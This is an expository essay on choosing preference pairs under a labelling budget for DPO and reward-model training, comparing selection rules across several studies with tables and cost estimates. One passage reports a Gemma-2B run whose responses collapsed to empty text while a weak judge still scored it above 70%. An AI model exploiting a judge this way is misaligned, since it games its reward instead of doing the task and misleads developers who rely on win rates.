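The case for prompts of intermediate difficulty is that they provide more comparisons between good and bad responses, not more between responses of similar quality. A group of $G$ answers with $k$ correct contains $k(G-k)$ pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which is highest when half the answers are right. The ten-response pool has 16 such pairs, and would have 25 if five responses were good. A pass-or-fail check gives the responses worth 5 and 4 the same reward, so it can't teach the model to prefer one over the other at any success rate.

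## Trials of pair selection under a labelling budget

In active learning, a partly trained model helps a developer decide which pairs to label. The model estimates how far apart two responses are in quality and how uncertain that estimate is, and a selection rule uses both numbers to choose pairs. If easy comparisons waste labels, selecting close pairs should work better than random selection, and selecting pairs with wide gaps should work worse.

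Trials of both kinds of rule have reported success, but another trial found almost no benefit from selection. All of them used reward models, language models or simulated judges instead of human labellers, so their labelling budgets count verdicts that cost very little to produce.

### Small implicit margins

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) made an early case for labelling close pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, first by imitation and then with DPO, and sampled eight responses from it, enough for 28 pairs, to each of 20,000 new prompts. Because the model had already been trained with DPO, the pairs had nonzero implicit margins. For each prompt, the researchers labelled either the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. In a second version, they drew one random pair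 per prompt and used the margin to decide which prompts to label.

PairRM, a model that compares two responses, supplied the labels. It also judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as a second judge. In both versions, selecting the pairs with the smallest margins gave better results than random selection, and selecting those with the largest margins gave worse results. Labelling the remaining 5,000 pairs in addition to the 15,000 with the smallest margins lowered the win rate.

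The large-margin pairs weren't easy comparisons, so this result doesn't show that easy comparisons waste labels. The model's preference matched PairRM's verdict on only 63% of the largest-margin pairs for each prompt, compared with 55% of the smallest-margin pairs. If accuracy was uniform within each group, a verdict gave 0.95 bits of new information on a large-margin pair and 0.99 on a small-margin pair, a difference too small to explain the results. A large implicit margin was a poor indicator of a wide quality gap, and it tended to occur with responses on which the model had already moved far from its starting point. Training on those pairs may have pushed the model further in a direction that was often wrong.

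Yang and colleagues also ran three rounds with 5,000 labels each. Selecting the pairs with the smallest margins improved the model in every round, while random selection helped for a round or two and then made it worse. Labelling more pairs in early rounds gave a win rate of 13.5% with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 13.1% for equal rounds and 12.1% for labelling more in later rounds. These differences are small enough to be noise.

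Every pair in the trial uses the same amount of the labelling budget, however hard it is to judge. Because PairRM does the labelling, the trial also leaves out the main drawback of labelling close pairs, which is that people judge them inconsistently.

### Choosing pairs for information

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label when training a reward model, including the D-optimal rule, which selects pairs that together give information about many features. At each step they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs. Each rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs, a strong reward model labelled them, and the team retrained the reward model under study on all the labels so far. That model was a small network whose inputs were fixed numerical summaries of the text, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes.

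Checking every possible set of pairs would take far too long, so the trial approximated the D-optimal choice. It calculated how much the determinant of the information matrix would change if a given pair counted slightly less, then kept the pairs with the largest effects. A "past-aware" version includes the information from earlier labels, so that a developer doesn't pay for the same information twice.

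Shen and colleagues tested the reward models by having them rank 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The two D-optimal rules gave the best and steadiest results across three language models and two Anthropic datasets. Smaller batches improved both rules, because each new choice could use more recent estimates. The paper presents these results as learning curves and does not give a single figure for how many labels the rules saved.

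The trial supports choosing informative pairs, but not choosing pairs just because they are close. Entropy sampling, which selects pairs only for predicted verdicts near 50-50, did worse than the D-optimal rules. It improved the most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such responses can have similar predicted rewards but very different features, so a close comparison between them probably teaches the reward model more.

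Noise can also change which rule works best. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated the ranking of schoolwork by paired comparisons in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. With low or moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most uncertain verdict recovered the ranking best. With the noisiest judges, a rule designed to spread the items' estimated qualities apart did better. However, a school needs to rank every piece of work, while a developer may only need to find the best responses.

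### Two labels from a pool of thirty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (ICML 2026) tested rules that favour pairs with a wide gap in predicted quality. Thirty open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answered each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model with 20 small output networks then scored each response. The average of the 20 scores was the predicted reward, and their spread gave upper and lower bounds on it. A selection rule picked two responses to each prompt, and Qwen3-235B scored them from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The higher-scoring one became the chosen response. After every 64 prompts, the reward model was trained on the new labels.

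Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a gambler plays two slot machines at a time and learns only which one did better. The gambler usually wants to find the best machines while playing bad ones as little as possible.

- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and picks the highest. It then draws again to pick the second response.
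- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then pairs it with its most threatening rival.
- InfoMax ignores quality and picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain.

The paper adds two new rules. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) picks the response with the highest score in the first draw and the one with the lowest score in the second. DeltaUCB picks the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound, which is the pair that could plausibly have the widest gap.

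Suppose every predicted reward in the ten-response pool is correct and has bounds of plus or minus 1. DTS and MaxMinLCB would pair the responses worth 5 and 4. DRTS and DeltaUCB would pair a good response with a bad one. InfoMax would pair two bad ones, because the logistic curve is steepest where rewards are equal.

The researchers used each set of pairs to train Tulu 3 8B with DPO and, separately, to train a new reward model. The DPO column below shows the average gain on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The starting average was 0.506. The last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, over a starting score of 0.290.

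| Rule | Responses to score per prompt | Average score of chosen | Average score of rejected | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Best of four and a random other | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best versus worst of 30 | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
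| DTS | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

DTS found excellent responses, as intended, but its pairs were worse for DPO than random ones. The four rules that gave much larger DPO gains all produced pairs with a wide gap in quality between the two responses.

The second row is especially useful because its chosen responses scored almost the same as those from DRTS. The rejected responses scored 3.81 in one case and 1.97 in the other, and the DPO gain rose from 0.036 to 0.127. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, the difference was 19 points. Pan and colleagues found that changing the rejected response moved the win rate on that benchmark by only about 3 points. The much wider range of models in this pool and the training settings may each explain part of the discrepancy.

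With prompts from three other datasets or dataset combinations, DRTS and DeltaUCB again gave about two to three times the DPO gain of random pairs. But the gains in the table are probably too high, because the researchers tuned each active rule's settings using its benchmark results, while random selection had no settings to tune. When they repeated the trial with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs in the main run came from AlpacaEval 2.

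Most of DRTS's gain depended on having weak models in the pool. In a separate test, DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest. For DPO, a developer may therefore gain more from adding weak models to a strong pool than from refining the selection rule.

### Why reward models and DPO favour different pairs

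The pairs from two fixed Qwen models gave the largest DPO gain but by far the smallest reward-model gain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes the small reward-model gain to a lack of variety. As in delta learning, a fixed pair of models lets the reward model predict labels from style alone, which helps little on a test with responses from many sources.

The same shortcut may do much less harm in DPO. A language model that learns to write more like Qwen3 32B and less like Qwen3 0.6B will often write better answers, even if it learns the larger model's style as well as its substance. DPO needs pairs that move the model towards better answers, but a reward model has to learn from its pairs how to compare many kinds of response.

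InfoMax shows the reverse pattern. Its pairs had mediocre chosen responses and narrow gaps, and they barely helped DPO. But they gave a reward-model gain of 0.297, slightly above the gain from random pairs. Uncertain comparisons between weak responses can correct a reward model's mistakes without giving the language model much worth imitating. DTS did badly on both measures. It mostly compared strong responses, so the reward model was trained on few bad ones.

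Random pairs do well for reward models because they cover all 30 models evenly, so DeltaUCB's advantage over them is modest and less certain than in DPO. In the five-seed repeat, DeltaUCB's average reward-model gain dropped from 0.339 to 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. That drop is about five standard deviations, so the repeat probably used different settings. With the other three sets of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.023 to 0.039, and the researchers treat differences of at least 0.02 as significant.

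The number of labels saved also depends on what the labels are used for. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough for DPO to outperform training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection.

### The choice of loss

Wide gaps had a much smaller advantage when the researchers replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO.

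| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Best of four and a random other | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Training on random pairs with SimPO gained 0.166, more than any rule gained with DPO. Most of SimPO's advantage over DPO on random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2. With SimPO, DRTS beat random selection by only 0.015, about one standard deviation between training runs. The large differences between rules under DPO may therefore partly reflect how little this version of DPO learned from pairs with narrower gaps.

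Selection could still reduce the number of labels needed with the other losses. DRTS and DeltaUCB approached their best results with far fewer pairs, while random selection needed a large dataset to reach similar results. A developer with 60,000 labels might do as well by changing the loss as by selecting pairs, but one with 5,000 would have more reason to choose the pairs carefully.

### When random selection wins

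*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection during online DPO, in which the model generates new responses as it trains. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated from how improbable the model's responses are, and then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The entropy estimate isn't divided by response length, so it also favours prompts that get long answers.

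The experiments used four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters, and each run was repeated with three random seeds. The table shows win rates against the starting model when a GPT-5 model supplied the labels. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Prompts | Judge | Random | Active rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
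| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random selection won every time. With weaker judges, the results were more mixed.

Oh and colleagues conclude that models with strong pretraining already produce informative pairs, which leaves selection little to add. But their rule selects pairs with large implicit margins, the same kind that did worse than random selection in the trial by Yang and colleagues. The two trials agree on this point, and neither contradicts *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which selects pairs using a separate reward model's scores and draws on responses from many models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A single small model's own responses vary less in quality than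 responses from such a pool.

The active rule sometimes seemed to prevent collapse, but these results don't establish that either it or random selection is safer, because one bad run can dominate an average of three. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness prompts with a weak reward model as judge, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points with random selection and 0.4 points with the active rule. On UltraFeedback prompts with the same judge, Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 points with random selection and lost 9.4 with the active rule.

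Win rates alone would have hidden some of these failures. In one run with Gemma-2B, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none. All 16 responses the researchers checked after 500 steps were empty, yet the judge's win rate was above 70%.

The trial covers one selection rule and no models above 7 billion parameters. It is good evidence against using that rule in similar conditions, but it does not show whether other rules would help or larger models would behave differently.

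### Labelling, generation and training

Selection methods that produce the same number of labelled pairs can require very different amounts of scoring and generation. Best-versus-worst selection and DRTS both produce one pair per prompt, but with 30 candidates, the judge must score all 30 for best-versus-worst selection and only two for DRTS. Both methods require the developer to generate all 30 responses, whereas random selection needs only two.

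*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports that generating responses to about 61,000 prompts took roughly 600 GPU hours. Scoring every response took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. The table scales these figures to each method, assuming an average response takes the same GPU time under every method.

| Method | Generation | Scoring | Selection | Total GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, all prompts | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
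| Best versus worst, all prompts | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,200 |
| DRTS, all prompts | 600 | 40 | 32 | 672 |
| DRTS, 10,000 prompts | 99 | 7 | 5 | 111 |

With DRTS, 10,000 pairs trained a better model than 60,000 random pairs, but producing them would take somewhat more computing time, an extra 31 GPU hours. If people supply the labels, that increase is trivial, because avoiding 50,000 comparisons at one minute each would save more than 800 hours of work. If a model supplies the labels, the main saving is in DPO training, which uses only a sixth as many pairs.

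The count also leaves out the labels used to train the Skywork model, which already scored responses well before it was built into the reward model that guided DRTS. A developer in a specialised field might have no such model, and would then have to use part of the labelling budget to train one before its predictions were useful.

In work by Oh and colleagues, one cycle of selecting and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. That 20-fold difference matters when a model labels pairs instantly, but the extra three minutes would matter much less if each cycle included several human comparisons. The stronger objection to the active rule is that it didn't improve the results.

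Another way to save is to choose which prompts to generate responses for. Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a method for this, called DOTA, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. It groups similar prompts, generates responses to a few from each group, and estimates how valuable the resulting pairs are. It then samples more prompts from the groups with valuable pairs, while limiting how often it returns to the same group. The paper reports results comparable to those from training on all the data, with a third of the computation.

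DOTA scores a pair by $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, so it favours pairs in which the model is more likely to write the rejected response. The paper argues that these pairs produce the largest gradients, but the size of a log-ratio doesn't determine how quickly it changes with the model's parameters. The score also rises when the chosen response is longer, since longer texts usually have lower probabilities. The reported saving is therefore more convincing than the explanation for it.

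### Spending $100 on the ten-response pool

Suppose a developer has $100 and many prompts, each with a pool like the earlier one, with eight bad responses and two good ones worth 5 and 4. Generating a response costs one cent, as does scoring one with a model judge. A human comparison costs $1. The active rules use an accurate reward model that costs nothing to run.

People can find both the best and the worst of ten responses in 13 comparisons. They first compare the responses in five pairs, then find the best of the five winners and the worst of the five losers. The table shows how many pairs the budget allows and how many of them compare a good response with a bad one.

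| Rule | Pairs with human labels | Good against bad | Pairs with a model judge | Good against bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98 | 35 | 2,500 | 889 |
| Best versus worst | 7 | 7 | 500 | 500 |
| Widest predicted gap | 90 | 90 | 833 | 833 |
| DTS | 90 | 0 | 833 | 0 |
| Closest predicted verdict | 90 | 0 | 833 | 0 |

With human labels, looking for pairs with a wide gap in quality yields more than twice as many good-against-bad pairs as random selection. Best-versus-worst selection yields only seven pairs, although the developer could also train on the other comparisons made to find them.

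With a model judge, random selection yields slightly more good-against-bad pairs than the wide-gap rule. The developer can discard the other pairs after scoring them, so active selection has no advantage if prompts are plentiful. Active selection becomes more useful when good responses are rare. If only 5% of responses were good, the wide-gap rule would yield about 330 such pairs, compared with about 240 from random selection.

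DTS uses the whole budget to compare the responses worth 5 and 4. Those labels could help a reward model tell good responses apart, although the human labels would often be wrong. The rule that selects the pair with the closest verdict only compares bad responses with each other.

Under the wide-gap rule, the developer also pays for verdicts that an accurate reward model can already predict. If the developer trusted those predictions and skipped the $1 comparisons, each pair would cost ten cents, and $100 would buy 1,000 pairs instead of 90. Unlabelled pairs can still be good for DPO, since the fixed Qwen pairs needed no labels and gave the largest DPO gain in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

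A direct test would train one model on the judge's labels for the pairs that DRTS selects, and another on the reward model's predictions for the same pairs. If both models improved equally, most of the judge's labels would have been unnecessary for DPO. Repeating the test after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 labels would show when the developer could stop paying for them.
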